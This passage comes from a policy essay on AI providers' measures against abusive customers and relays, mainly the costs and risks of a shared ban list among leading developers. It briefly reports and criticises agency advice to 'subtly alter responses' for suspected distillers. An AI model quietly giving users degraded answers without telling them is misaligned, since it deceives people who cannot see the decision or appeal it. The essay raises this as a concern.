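Even without a law, developers can require a gateway, as a condition of its own key, to verify high-risk customers, pass on a safety identifier for each one and answer questions about abuse. A small gateway may reasonably object that it can't afford an investigations team and that its customers chose it for privacy, but it would have to look up the person behind an identifier only after a serious flag. Such a contract has no effect on a relay that uses fraudulent accounts and never signed anything. The realistic legal tools against relays are a lawsuit, a website seizure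 and referrals to the police, all of which Microsoft used against Storm-2139.

### The case for a shared ban list

A stronger measure would be a shared list of banned customers whom every provider would refuse to serve. The Forum's published terms allow members to share information about threat actors but don't require them to adopt each other's bans. A shared list would remove the delay in which a banned customer can carry on elsewhere while the next provider gathers its own evidence. It would work best against someone who uses the same company, bank card or servers each time.

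A shared list of banned names may block honest people more effectively than the relays it was meant to stop, because the most persistent offenders are the best placed to avoid it. The biology platform's developer returned within days under new identities, and relays expect to lose accounts. A wrongly banned customer will usually apply to the next provider under their own name and be refused.

An automatic shared ban list would also multiply the effects of mistakes. Suppose five providers each wrongly ban 200 different customers a year, with no overlap between providers. Without the list, each of those 1,000 customers could still turn to the other four providers, but with it they would lose access to all five. Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its bans in the first half of 2026, and an automatic list could have spread each of those mistakes to every other member before Anthropic corrected it.

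The agencies' advice to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers would make some errors even harder to discover. A wrongly listed researcher might receive slightly worse answers from every provider and conclude that the models were bad at the subject. They couldn't appeal, because nobody would have told them about the decision.

Providers would avoid much of this harm by treating another provider's ban as a tip to investigate. Suppose a provider receives 100 names, 80 malicious and 20 innocent, and checks their activity with a classifier that catches 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It would flag 72 of the malicious accounts and almost certainly none of the innocent ones. But if the 20 are all security testers whose ordinary work triggers every provider's classifier, it may flag them too, in which case more than one in five flagged accounts would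 be innocent. A second check helps only if it uses information the first provider didn't consider, such as a tester's contract with a client.

A shared list would also give its members power over their competitors. The Forum's six members sell leading models, and three of them run the largest clouds. Anthropic already restricts the use of Claude to develop competing models. If breaking that restriction were grounds for listing, a start-up could lose access to nearly every leading model for trying to build its own. The Senate bill's information-sharing exemption does not permit boycotts, which seems a sensible limit. Many people are also suspicious of the companies' motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that developers of closed models stand to gain when policymakers worry about open ones.

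If providers do create a list, they could confine it to serious harms such as attacks on hospitals, leave out commercial disputes, and record the evidence with each name. Entries should expire, and someone outside the companies should hear appeals. These conditions would make the list shorter and reduce some of the speed that made it attractive. Providers could still exchange jailbreaks and relay addresses immediately, since a mistake in those excludes far fewer people.

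Even a well-run list can only keep banned customers out of member companies. Just Security notes that the Forum includes neither SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, nor any start-up, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other companies. Each new member leaves banned customers with one fewer provider to switch to, but also gives another company access to sensitive warnings. A member with a financial reason to accept customers that others reject may not act on those warnings. A company that hosts open-weight models could join and close accounts like any other provider, but someone who has downloaded a model such as Kimi K3 to their own hardware has no account to close.
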